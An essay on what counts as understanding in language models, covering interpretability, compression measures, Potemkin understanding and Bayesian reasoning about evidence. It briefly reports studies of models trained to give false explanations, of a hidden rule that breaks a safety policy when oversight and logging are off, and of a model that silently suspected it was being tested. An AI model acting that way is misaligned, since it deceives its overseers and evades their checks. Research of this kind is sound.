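Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would require an explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer as well as its outputs. This excludes an algorithm that gets the right answers by different steps. But someone still has to decide how to translate activations into steps, and the strictness of the requirement depends on that translation. The proofs by Wu and colleagues add a useful check because an explanation has to shorten the proof or strengthen the guarantee. An elaborate mapping that did the whole calculation itself would probably save no time. So far, though, this approach has worked only on very small tasks, and nobody could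 prove much about a large language model this way.

Researchers could also accept that a network has several correct explanations, as Williams and colleagues do for sets of features. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic version of this view, in which an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. Accepting several explanations works well when they are compatible, as when one person describes a network by its trigonometry and another by its approximate remainders. We could similarly say that clock and pizza networks have different kinds of understanding of the same sums. It works less well when the explanations conflict. If one explanation says that the middle layer of the card-shuffling network multiplies matrices and another says that it doesn't, they can't both be true, even if both are useful.

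## Compression as an internal measure of understanding

If what matters is that one compact structure covers many cases, whatever its design, it would help to measure how compact the structure is. We could use this measure to group the clock and pizza networks together and still distinguish both from a stored table. Some philosophers go further and hold that understanding is itself a kind of compression.

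### A compact core and a way to unpack it

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, begins by comparing himself with his logic students. Just after cramming for an exam, they might be able to recite more facts about logic than he can, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that he has never memorised. But he can rebuild the derivation from a few basic facts, rules and rules of thumb. In his view, understanding logic consists in being able to do this, rather than the ability being a result of understanding.

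His definition compares how well two people understand something in a given context. One understands it better to the extent that she has a representation and a process that together generate more useful information about it from an accurate and more minimal starting point. She must also have some idea of which information is relevant. For example, being able to list the fonts in a logic textbook doesn't help someone do better in a logic exam.

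Wilkenfeld knew a graduate student who memorised an entire proof that a certain logical system is sound. If the student had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost, whereas an experienced logician could have filled the gap. The logician also has to remember some things, such as the rules of the system and how a proof by induction works, but she can work out far more from them.

Compression in Wilkenfeld's sense demands more than making a file smaller. A zip file gives back only the original, character for character, while a logician who has compressed a proof words it differently each time and can apply what she has stored to new cases. Wilkenfeld also discounts compressions that no person could use. For example, a rule for a run of similar symbols in a proof would shorten the text without helping anyone understand the proof.

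He admits he relies mostly on his own intuitions about cases. He treats understanding as a state of persons, although he expects that different mechanisms could produce it, so applying his account to a neural network goes beyond what he claims. *Compressing Graphs*, a later article in the journal *Erkenntnis*, combines his idea with the view that understanding is a grasp of connections. It models the content of a person's understanding as a graph, a set of linked points, that can be compressed.

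### Counting the bits

Wilkenfeld takes his measure of compression from statistics. The minimum description length principle compares hypotheses by the number of bits needed to state each one and then to state the data with its help:

total length = L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a table of heights and the times objects took to fall from them. The table can be shortened to the formula for falling bodies, the heights, and the small differences between the measured and predicted times. A bad formula would leave large differences, which take many bits to state. A formula with a separate term for every measurement would leave no differences, but it would be about as long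 as the table.

The table for addition modulo 113 shows how much a rule can save. It has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, and each takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to state because it is one of 113 numbers.

| Way of describing the table | Approximate length in bits |
|---|---|
| Every entry | 87,000 |
| One entry for each pair such as 55 + 71 and 71 + 55 (6,441 entries) | 44,000 |
| The first row, with the instruction to shift it one place for each new row | 770, plus the instruction |
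| A program of about 60 characters that computes (a + b) mod 113 for every a and b | Under 500 |

All four descriptions reproduce the table exactly, so L(D|H) is zero. A rule that got 1% of the entries wrong would need about 128 corrections, each taking 13.6 bits to identify the wrong entry and 6.8 bits to give the right answer. The corrections would total about 2,600 bits, still far fewer than the table takes. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) points out that a look-up table saves nothing by this measure, because L(D|H) is zero but L(H) is as long as the data.

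Some data have no shorter description. In Grünwald's example, a one-line program can print a 10,000-digit sequence that repeats "0001" 2,500 times, but the results of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin almost certainly can't be shortened at all.

### Complexity that rises and then falls

DeMoss and colleagues measured L(H) for small transformers that learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The hypothesis H here is the trained network, so L(H) is the size of the smallest file that can store a working version of it. Compressing the raw weights reveals very little, because they are full of noise from random initialization and training. When the researchers compressed them with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, the file size hardly changed during training.

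They therefore removed detail that the network doesn't need before compressing it:

1. Replace each table of weights with an approximation built from fewer independent patterns (a low-rank approximation).
2. Round the resulting numbers to evenly spaced values.
3. Check that the network's error on its training data has changed by less than a fixed tolerance.
4. Compress the result with bzip2 and record the file size.
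5. Repeat with other settings and keep the smallest file that passes the check.

The size of the smallest file is an upper limit on the simplified network's complexity, because a better method might produce a smaller file. The method reportedly compresses networks 30 to 40 times better than naive approaches.

They trained the networks on 20% of the table for addition and multiplication and 30% for subtraction and division, with six random starting points for each task. With regularisation, complexity rose while the networks memorised the training examples and fell as they began to get new ones right. This pattern appeared at several tolerances, and it fits the training phases that Nanda and colleagues found in their modular-addition network. Networks trained without regularisation memorised the examples, stayed complex and never generalised. Nanda and colleagues had to know their network's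 five frequencies to follow its progress, but this measure works even if nobody knows what method the network has learned.

Whether the rise and fall appears depends on the compression method. When DeMoss and colleagues rounded the weights without approximating them first, they no longer saw it for addition and subtraction in networks trained with the ordinary penalty on large weights. Their own training method also penalises the number of independent patterns in the weights. This pushed networks trained that way towards a better score, because the approximation step favours weights with fewer such patterns.

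The compressed network is also still large in absolute terms. By a rough count, a one-layer network has about 225,000 weights, which take some 7 million bits at 32 bits each. Compressed to a fortieth of that size, it would take about 180,000 bits, twice the length of the whole addition table. The fall in compressed size is evidence that the network replaced memorised cases with something simpler, but its description of addition is still much longer than the rule. DeMoss and colleagues also tried a mathematical guarantee that limits a network's error on new examples if the network is simple enough for the size of its training set, but none of their networks was simple enough to get a useful limit.

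### How precisely the weights must be set

Another way to measure a network's complexity is by how precisely one must specify its weights for it to keep working. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) does this with the local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory.

If a network has only two weights, x and y, and its error is x² + y², the settings with an error below a tolerance ε fill a circle whose area is proportional to ε. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter makes this area 100 times smaller, so it takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 more bits to pick out a good setting. If the error is just x², y makes no difference, and the good settings fill a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε. The same change in tolerance makes the strip only 10 times narrower, so it takes only 3.3 more bits.

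In general, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the circle and ½ for the strip. If every weight matters as it does in the circle, λ is half the number of weights, and redundancy makes it smaller. Urdshals and colleagues connect λ to description length by proving that, if the network could represent the true source of the data exactly, there is a code whose extra length over the ideal code grows approximately as λ log n, where n is the number of examples. Loss curvature, which Merullo and colleagues used to separate memorising weights from shared ones, can be the same where λ differs. An error of x⁴ and an error that doesn't depend on x both have zero curvature at x = 0, but λ is ¼ for the first and 0 for the second.

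For a large network, researchers can only estimate λ. They vary the weights at random near their trained values and measure the average rise in error. Urdshals and colleagues did this for the Pythia family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many checkpoints during training. Separately, they rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until its error rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of values a model needed increased linearly with its estimated λ (R² = 0.98). This is good evidence that the two methods measure the same thing, although the linear fit leaves out some checkpoints. The researchers also warn that the estimates of λ are sensitive to their settings and probably differ from the true values.

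In the Pythia models, λ rose during training, so later versions were harder to compress. Complexity fell in the arithmetic networks once they generalised. The results are compatible, because a small network has one rule to find while a language model keeps learning new facts and patterns. But low complexity alone can't be a sign of understanding, since an early version of a Pythia model would score better than the finished one because it had learned less. A complexity figure is informative only alongside a measure of how well the network predicts, which is why minimum description length adds the two terms.

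### Measuring the researchers' explanation

Description length can also help researchers choose between explanations of a network. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending a layer's activations to a friend. The friend already has the directions of the features, so the sender only has to say which features are active and how strongly. For each token this takes at most about

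k × (B + log₂ D) bits,

where k is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each strength and D is the total number of features. An autoencoder for GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 needs 1,405 bits per token if B is 7. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, at the same precision, takes 5,376.

At the opposite extreme, an autoencoder could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, like Block's tape. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the description length at 13,993 bits, but they appear to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest description of the three, though the comparison favors it unfairly because it loses about 7% of the variation in the activations and the other two lose none. The calculation also leaves out the number of bits needed to describe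 the features themselves, which would be astronomical for a list of every possible text.

They then trained autoencoders of different sizes on pictures of handwritten digits and compared those that had equal reconstruction error. Autoencoders with many active features learned small fragments of digits, and very sparse ones learned features that looked like whole digits from the data. The one with the shortest description learned strokes that could occur in several digits. This is a nice result because a person would probably also choose strokes as the parts of a digit.

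Minimising description length also corrects the bias of sparse autoencoders towards combined features. Suppose that "red" and "car" each apply to half of all texts, independently. Encoding them as two features takes 2 bits per text. Using three features, "red car", "red but not car" and "car but not red", takes about 2.4 bits, although fewer features are active on average (0.75 instead of 1). The three features are therefore sparser but take more bits to describe. If red things were nearly always cars, with both properties present in 45% of texts and each alone in 5%, the three features would take only about 1.6 bits and the two features would still take 2, so the combined feature would be worth having.

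Ayonrinde and colleagues don't think a short description is enough to make an explanation interpretable. They also require that people can understand each feature without checking all the others, because thousands of features have far too many combinations for anyone to keep in mind. A description can also be short even if the network doesn't use it, so this test is better at comparing explanations than at showing what the network understands.

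### Human categories and model categories

If understanding is compression, a system that compresses more should understand better. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) argues that language models compress concepts more than people do and lose meaning as a result. The paper compares the internal representations of more than 40 models, from 300 million to 72 billion parameters, with data from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how typical items are of a category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Together, the experiments cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

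They first clustered each model's representations of the items. In each model's best layer, the clusters agreed with human categories at about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

The models did much worse on typicality. If they organised birds as people do, their representation of "bird" should be closer to "robin" than to "penguin". The correlation between this closeness and human ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. This is the better evidence that models miss fine distinctions. But distance between two representations is a crude measure, and a model could store typicality in some other form. Xu and colleagues found a much closer match with human similarity ratings when they gave a model worked examples.

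To test compression, Shani and colleagues scored each way of grouping the items by

score = (bits that an item's category gives about which item it is) + (average squared distance from the centre of its category).

Lower scores are better. With 34 equal categories, the first term would be log₂ 34, or about 5.1 bits. The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. The researchers conclude that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep "inefficient" categories that help them reason flexibly.

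This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The researchers made the models' clusters with k-means, which tries to minimise the squared distance between the items in a group and the group's centre, and the second term of the score measures that same distance. They also measured distance in the models' representations, so they compared groups fitted to that space with groups that people formed without it. Human categories might look just as compact in a space built from human judgements. The score also had no clear relation to how well the models did on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation −0.20). This counts against treating a better compression score as better understanding, even if the comparison with people is sound.

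### When a short description isn't enough

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A programming language with a built-in command for printing addition tables could describe the addition table modulo 113 in a few bits. Grünwald explains that this matters less as the data grow, because the shortest programs for the same data in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the amount of data. But with little data, the choice of language can determine which hypothesis is selected. Researchers can mostly avoid the problem when comparing two stages of one network by using the same tool for both, but not when comparing a network with a person, because nobody knows how to write down what a person knows in the same code.

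Mathematicians have also proved that no program can find the shortest description of every dataset. For example, a file compressor would not detect the pattern in the digits of π, although a short program can generate them. A short compressed description is therefore good evidence that a network contains a compact structure, but a long one may only mean that the compression tool missed it.

A more basic objection is that file compressors compress data without understanding it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a zip file may give no more understanding than the original, but reply that explanations are the particular compressions that help people understand. That is reasonable for explanations, but it would be circular as a definition of understanding. Wilkenfeld has a better answer, because his definition also requires the ability to generate relevant information and some sense of what is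 relevant. Zip files, pocket calculators and the network that adds modulo 113 all lack that sense. Claude 3.5 Haiku does better, since it also adds when the text contains no explicit sum.

This answer relies heavily on usefulness. A commentator suggested to Wilkenfeld that an account based on useful knowledge would work as well. He replied that understanding means applying what one has to new cases, and that someone who can derive one new consequence of a theory isn't on a par with someone who can produce whole new proofs. His reply is convincing that understanding depends on how much a person can generate, but less convincing that it depends on how little she starts from.

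Wilkenfeld argues that understanding can be a form of compression even when it adds detail. Someone who knows that heat comes from the motion of vast numbers of molecules understands it better than someone who knows only that it flows from hot things to cold ones. But the first person doesn't keep track of every molecule. They have a general picture and a way of working out details when they need them, which is much simpler than the gas itself. Measured in bits, a longer hypothesis gives better compression overall if it shortens the description of the data by more than the length it adds.

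Finally, a short code may be useless to its holder. Logicians can replace "not", "and" and "or" with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where p|q means "not both p and q". "Not p" becomes p|p, and "p and q" becomes (p|q)|(p|q). This system has fewer basic parts, but its proofs are much harder to follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys used it to argue that greater unity doesn't always bring greater understanding. Wilkenfeld answers that most people could only memorise such proofs, so for them the system isn't really a compression. Similarly, a rule that researchers could extract from a network's weights doesn't help the network unless its later layers can use it.

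### What compression adds to the tiers

Compression could not replace the three tiers, because a single number doesn't show what a system connects. A network that has learned history and one that has learned chess could have the same description length. Compression is also a poor guide to the middle tier, since a model that learns thousands of unrelated facts, such as Marie Curie's profession, will probably become more complex as its understanding of the state of the world improves. As for concepts, Beckmann and Queloz note that efficient compression requires internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text, but they deny that this correlation alone makes the variables representations.

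Compression could rank different mechanisms for the same task, since the rule for addition modulo 113 is much shorter than a table of all the answers. But it wouldn't rank the tiers. The induction circuit, for example, is very compact but falls below the top tier.

Compression is most useful as supporting evidence for the top tier. A fall in complexity, together with better answers to new problems, suggests that a network has replaced memorised cases with a general method. Researchers can use this measure without knowing what the method is, so they avoid the chauvinism of requiring a particular circuit. However, DeMoss and colleagues and Urdshals and colleagues measured whole networks. In a language model with billions of weights, a saving of 87,000 bits on one table would be too small to detect among everything else the model was learning. To measure a single ability, researchers would first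 have to isolate the weights responsible for it, which would again require tracing circuits.

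## Whether internal evidence settles more than behavioural tests

Tracing circuits is slow, but it sometimes reveals things that well-chosen questions wouldn't. For about 8,000 epochs, the network that adds modulo 113 was learning a general method with no sign of it in its answers. Many failures of understanding, however, show up in a model's answers once a tester asks for more than a definition.

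### Defining a concept and misapplying it

OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme when researchers asked it to. It then failed to write lines that followed the scheme, and when asked, it recognised that its own words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this failure after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

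Mancoridis and colleagues start their argument from exams, which cover only a few of the possible questions about a subject. Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake. They call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept would answer all of them correctly. A model that can go wrong in ways people don't could pass a keystone without understanding the concept.

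"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed to use the ones they had defined correctly. They got 40% of tasks wrong when they had to produce an example under extra conditions, and 40% when they had to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. When they only had to say whether an example fitted, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half for guessing.

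The researchers also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classify it as one or the other. On a scale from 0 (the model always agreed with itself) to 1 (it did no better than chance), the models averaged 0.22, with GPT-4o at 0.64 and o3-mini at 0.03. This test distinguishes a model that has a consistent but mistaken concept from one that applies the concept inconsistently.

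The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they didn't give people the same tasks. Students also recite definitions they can't apply. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Researchers found these failures without looking inside a model. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models contain conflicting representations of the same idea, but they didn't check this claim about internal structure. A model might have one feature for slant rhyme that it uses well in definitions and badly in poems, or it might recite the definition with one mechanism and write poems with an unrelated one. Both explanations fit the models' answers, and researchers could try to decide between them by tracing the circuits.

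Whether that would matter depends on what understanding is. Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that sorts strings of text into valid and invalid uses, and they say a system understands the concept if its function is the correct one. By this standard, a complete list of correct verdicts would count as understanding haikus, as Block's tape would. Internal structure would matter only as evidence of how the system would answer questions it hasn't yet been tested on.

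### Predicting answers to unfamiliar questions

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether internal structure could help predict if the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 would answer correctly when a question differed from those they had studied.

In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had identified the intermediate steps, such as checking whether the price is above the lower limit, and researchers can locate the results of these steps in the model's activations. Huang and colleagues copied an intermediate result from a new question into the model's runs on other questions that it had answered correctly. If the model then gave the same answer as it had to the new question, that answer probably came from the usual method,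 so they predicted that it was correct. An answer that depended on something irrelevant, such as the wording, would often change in these runs.

They compared this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

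| Task | Model's confidence | Probe at the end of the question | Copying intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, familiar questions | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Price limits, lira sign instead of dollar sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Who received the milk, familiar questions | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Who received the milk, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice exam in many subjects, familiar questions | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

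The probe was best on familiar price questions but lost most of its advantage when the currency changed. It had apparently learned a pattern that correlated with right answers but did not help produce them. Copying intermediate results was the best method in eight of ten unfamiliar settings.

The internal method did no better than confidence on familiar exam questions. Huang and colleagues think this is because law and algebra questions share little except the multiple-choice format, so researchers know hardly any of the mechanism. The method therefore works best where someone has already done most of the interpretability research. The comparison also left out stronger behavioural methods, such as asking each question in several wordings, which might have exposed some of the same errors.

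A second study, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), found that internal patterns can predict behaviour without helping to produce it. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The string "(())" satisfies both rules. The training data contained no strings like "))((", which satisfies only the counting rule.

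All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they gave different answers for strings like "))((". Some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, although they can't have used this rule for familiar strings, where it would often have been wrong.

Li and colleagues found two kinds of attention head that, on familiar strings, distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from other positions. Networks with either kind were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. They then removed the heads' attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with one kind of head became worse at following the rule, as expected, but networks with the other kind became better. The second kind was therefore a sign that a network would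 follow the rule, even though it interfered with doing so. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where researchers can link red hair with tolerance of painkillers without first working out the mechanism.

The same edit lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Removing a component may therefore seem harmless in tests on familiar strings but still lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

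These results seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who found that causally active features were the most reliable predictors. But Huang and colleagues predicted which of a single model's answers would be right, while Li and colleagues compared many networks to see which had learned which rule. Li and colleagues' approach is hard to use on a large commercial model because nobody has hundreds of versions of it whose rules are already known.

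Testing the networks on a few strings such as "))((" would also have shown which rule each one followed. The internal evidence was useful because it gave a warning before anyone tried those strings. This matters for language models because testers rarely know which unusual inputs to try.

### How much internal tools add to ordinary questioning

A fair test of tools that examine a model's internals has to compare them with what a tester could learn from questions and answers alone. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on 720 models adapted from Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Each model learned a hidden rule for making yes-or-no decisions based on one to four of ten listed facts. For example, a model might break a safety policy only if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

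Some models were trained to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a confident but false explanation, and some had no training in explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was given ten cases with a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and guessed the rule behind them. Another language model then used this guess to predict the original model's decisions in 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

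| Extra information | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Of the three internal tools in the table, only relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributes to a decision, helped consistently. It was even better at identifying which facts a rule used. The other tools' scores mostly reflected which facts were present, not whether the rule depended on them. When GPT-5.1 saw only three cases, relevance patching raised accuracy by about ten points in the two groups without truthful explanations.

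The experiment used a small model, artificial rules and ten randomly chosen cases. A tester who could choose the cases would change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changed. Relevance patching estimates roughly the same thing from the model's internals, so some of its benefit may come from making up for badly chosen cases.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

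gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

I is the information an internal tool adds about the model's decision on a new case, when the tester already has earlier observations, any explanation and the new case itself. It is measured in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. A tool that adds 0.01 nats can raise the best possible accuracy by at most about seven percentage points. If the tester had already seen the model's decision on every possible case, I would be zero, and no internal tool could improve the predictions. Internal evidence helps with prediction only because behavioural evidence is incomplete, as it always is for a language model.

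Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of a leading model's behaviour current methods explain. The closest figure is from 2025, when Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers often report how much of the variation in a layer's activations a sparse autoencoder reproduces, but that figure is a poor substitute. The autoencoders in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduced 80–90% of the variation in nearly every part of a 70-million-parameter model. They did about equally well on an untrained copy, which had no competent behaviour to explain.

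### Whether internal evidence is circular

A sceptic can object that internal parts can't be an independent check on behaviour, because researchers name features after the texts that activate them and judge components by their effects on the output.

In a competition organised by Štefánik and colleagues, entrants judge a model's robustness from its internal states. The organisers check these judgements by changing details of a mathematics problem, such as the side lengths of a triangle, and seeing whether the model still solves it. If the internal evidence and the behavioural test disagree, the competition counts the internal evidence as wrong.

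The labels can also depend on how researchers produce them. Many researchers now have a language model label each feature, then score the label by how well it matches the texts that activate the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) measured the sources of variation in these scores, using four kinds of score on two models. The choice of texts accounted for more than 60% of the variation in six of the eight comparisons. For one score on the larger model, the wording of the prompt accounted for 57%.

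Friedman and Duede add that probes tend to project researchers' own concepts onto a model. They mention Othello-GPT, where probing for different categories gives quite a different picture of the board. But that case also shows that probe results can count against researchers' concepts, because the probes for "black" and "white" did badly.

The best reply to the circularity objection is that an intervention tests more than the observations behind a label. Lindsey and colleagues identified Haiku's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 while studying arithmetic, but its label implied that it would matter wherever the model adds such numbers. Replacing the feature changed the year Haiku gave in a journal citation, a test the label could easily have failed. Similarly, people first trusted thermometers when they agreed with touch, and later used them to correct touch.

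This reply works only if researchers test a component's label on cases unlike those that suggested it. Otherwise they may miss effects such as those Li and colleagues found, which appeared only on unfamiliar strings. Researchers also still measure an intervention by its effect on behaviour, so it can test claims about what a component does but can't show that behaviour is the wrong standard for understanding.

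### Three claims about internal evidence

People who recommend looking inside models may be making any of three claims:

1. Internal findings are evidence of understanding.
2. Internal findings are better evidence than behaviour.
3. Understanding consists in having the right internal organisation.

The studies by Huang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues support the claim that internal findings are evidence. Someone who thinks understanding is purely an ability can accept this, because internal findings help predict what a system can do. Friedman and Duede accept it too, since they want to combine internal tools with behavioural tests.

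Whether internal findings are better evidence depends on the question and on what else the tester can do. They were better for following a network's progress towards a general method and for judging answers to price questions in a new currency. Behaviour was enough to find misapplied concepts, and in Zhong and colleagues' experiment a truthful explanation was more useful than any internal tool. Internal evidence has the clearest advantage when the test may change the behaviour. Gilestro cites Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026), who found internal signs that a model suspected it was being tested, although it didn't say so. Barez and colleagues worry about this kind of case when they say that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deception.

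Grzankowski's argument against black-box testing supports treating internals as evidence, and in some cases as better evidence than behaviour. Neither it nor the experiments support the claim that understanding *consists in* internal organisation, just as diagnosing measles from a rash doesn't imply that measles is a rash. The attention heads that Li and colleagues studied predicted the nesting rule while interfering with it, so an internal feature can be a reliable sign of something without being part of it.

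The main support for the third claim is Block's thought experiment, in which a machine gives sensible replies but seems to understand nothing. If that judgement is right, internal organisation matters for its own sake. But the pocket calculator suggests that a general method isn't sufficient for understanding, and the clock and pizza networks suggest that no particular method is necessary. Someone who accepts Block's judgement still has to say which kinds of organisation count.

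### Updating on both kinds of evidence

Gilestro proposes that behaviour and mechanism should both count towards the same verdict. Turing's test gives mechanism no formal role, which he thinks left critics free to ignore a system's mechanism when its behaviour was impressive and to bring it up when they wanted to resist calling the system intelligent. He asks readers to imagine finding an existing language model, unchanged, on an alien space probe. He suspects many people would think it more likely to be intelligent than they do now, although the only difference would be that they didn't know its history. He accepts that this history is evidence, but wants people to state how much weight they give it.

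Bayes' rule gives a way to do this. The odds of a hypothesis after a finding are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if the alternative is. Suppose a model does sums either by a general rule or by looking up stored answers. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Probability if general rule | Probability if look-up | Resulting probability of a general rule |
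|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | – | – | 20% |
| It gets ordinary sums right | 0.95 | 0.60 | 28% |
| *Then either* removing one circuit damages all kinds of sums | 0.70 | 0.05 | 85% |
| *Or instead* it gets long, unfamiliar sums right | 0.90 | 0.05 | 88% |

The odds start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. Getting ordinary sums right multiplies them by 0.95/0.60, which gives about 0.40, or a probability of 28%. This is weak evidence because a stored table would often get them right too. Finding the circuit multiplies the odds by 14, to about 5.5, or a probability of 85%. A harder behavioural test would raise the odds slightly more. The strength of the evidence depends on how well a finding separates the two hypotheses, not on whether it comes from inside the model.

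The circuit is strong evidence only because the example assumes that researchers would rarely find one in a look-up system. If they allow mappings so flexible that any algorithm can be found in any network, they will find a "general rule" in both kinds of system, and the probability stays at 28%. If they found the circuit by studying the sums that the model had just got right, the finding partly repeats the test result, and its factor should be smaller than 14 to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

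Failing to find a circuit can be very weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose the tools find a general circuit in only 25% of the models that have one, and wrongly report one in 5% of the models that don't. A failed search then multiplies the odds that a model has a general circuit by 0.75/0.95, which lowers the probability only from about 28% to about 24%.

Gilestro is inconsistent about how to use mechanism in the calculation. At one point he uses it to set the starting probability, and later he treats it as evidence alongside behaviour. Either approach can work as long as we don't use the same finding for both. His hypothesis is also that a system is intelligent, whereas the example above compares two ways of doing sums. We can be nearly certain that a calculator uses a general rule, so a high probability that a system uses one doesn't imply a high probability that it understands.

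### Disagreements that no measurement can settle

If real understanding requires a further property that makes no observable difference, every factor in such a calculation is 1 and the odds never change. Gilestro concludes that there is no good reason to include such a property in an account of intelligence, and he treats consciousness as a separate question. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can reply that they know from their own experience that consciousness makes a difference, but they can't use this to judge a machine.

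This objection doesn't apply to Block's view, because researchers could find the internal differences between his machine and a system with a general method. But finding them wouldn't settle his disagreement with someone who identifies understanding with ability. The two could agree on every detail of the tape and the list of replies and still disagree about whether the machine understands the conversation.

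Other disagreements have the same form. One person may say that a system understands addition if it has a general method, and another that it must also know when adding is useful. They could agree that Haiku adds when processing astronomical tables and that a calculator doesn't, and still disagree about whether the calculator understands addition. Similarly, if a model has a good circuit that a shortcut often overrides, measurement can show how often this happens, but not how often it can happen before the model no longer counts as understanding.

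People can still give reasons for one standard over another. Someone who only wants correct translations may care about ability, while a teacher who has to predict where a student will go wrong also has reason to care about the method. But measurement can't settle the choice. Two people could accept every number in the table above and still disagree about whether 85% is the probability that the model understands addition or only the probability that it uses a general rule.
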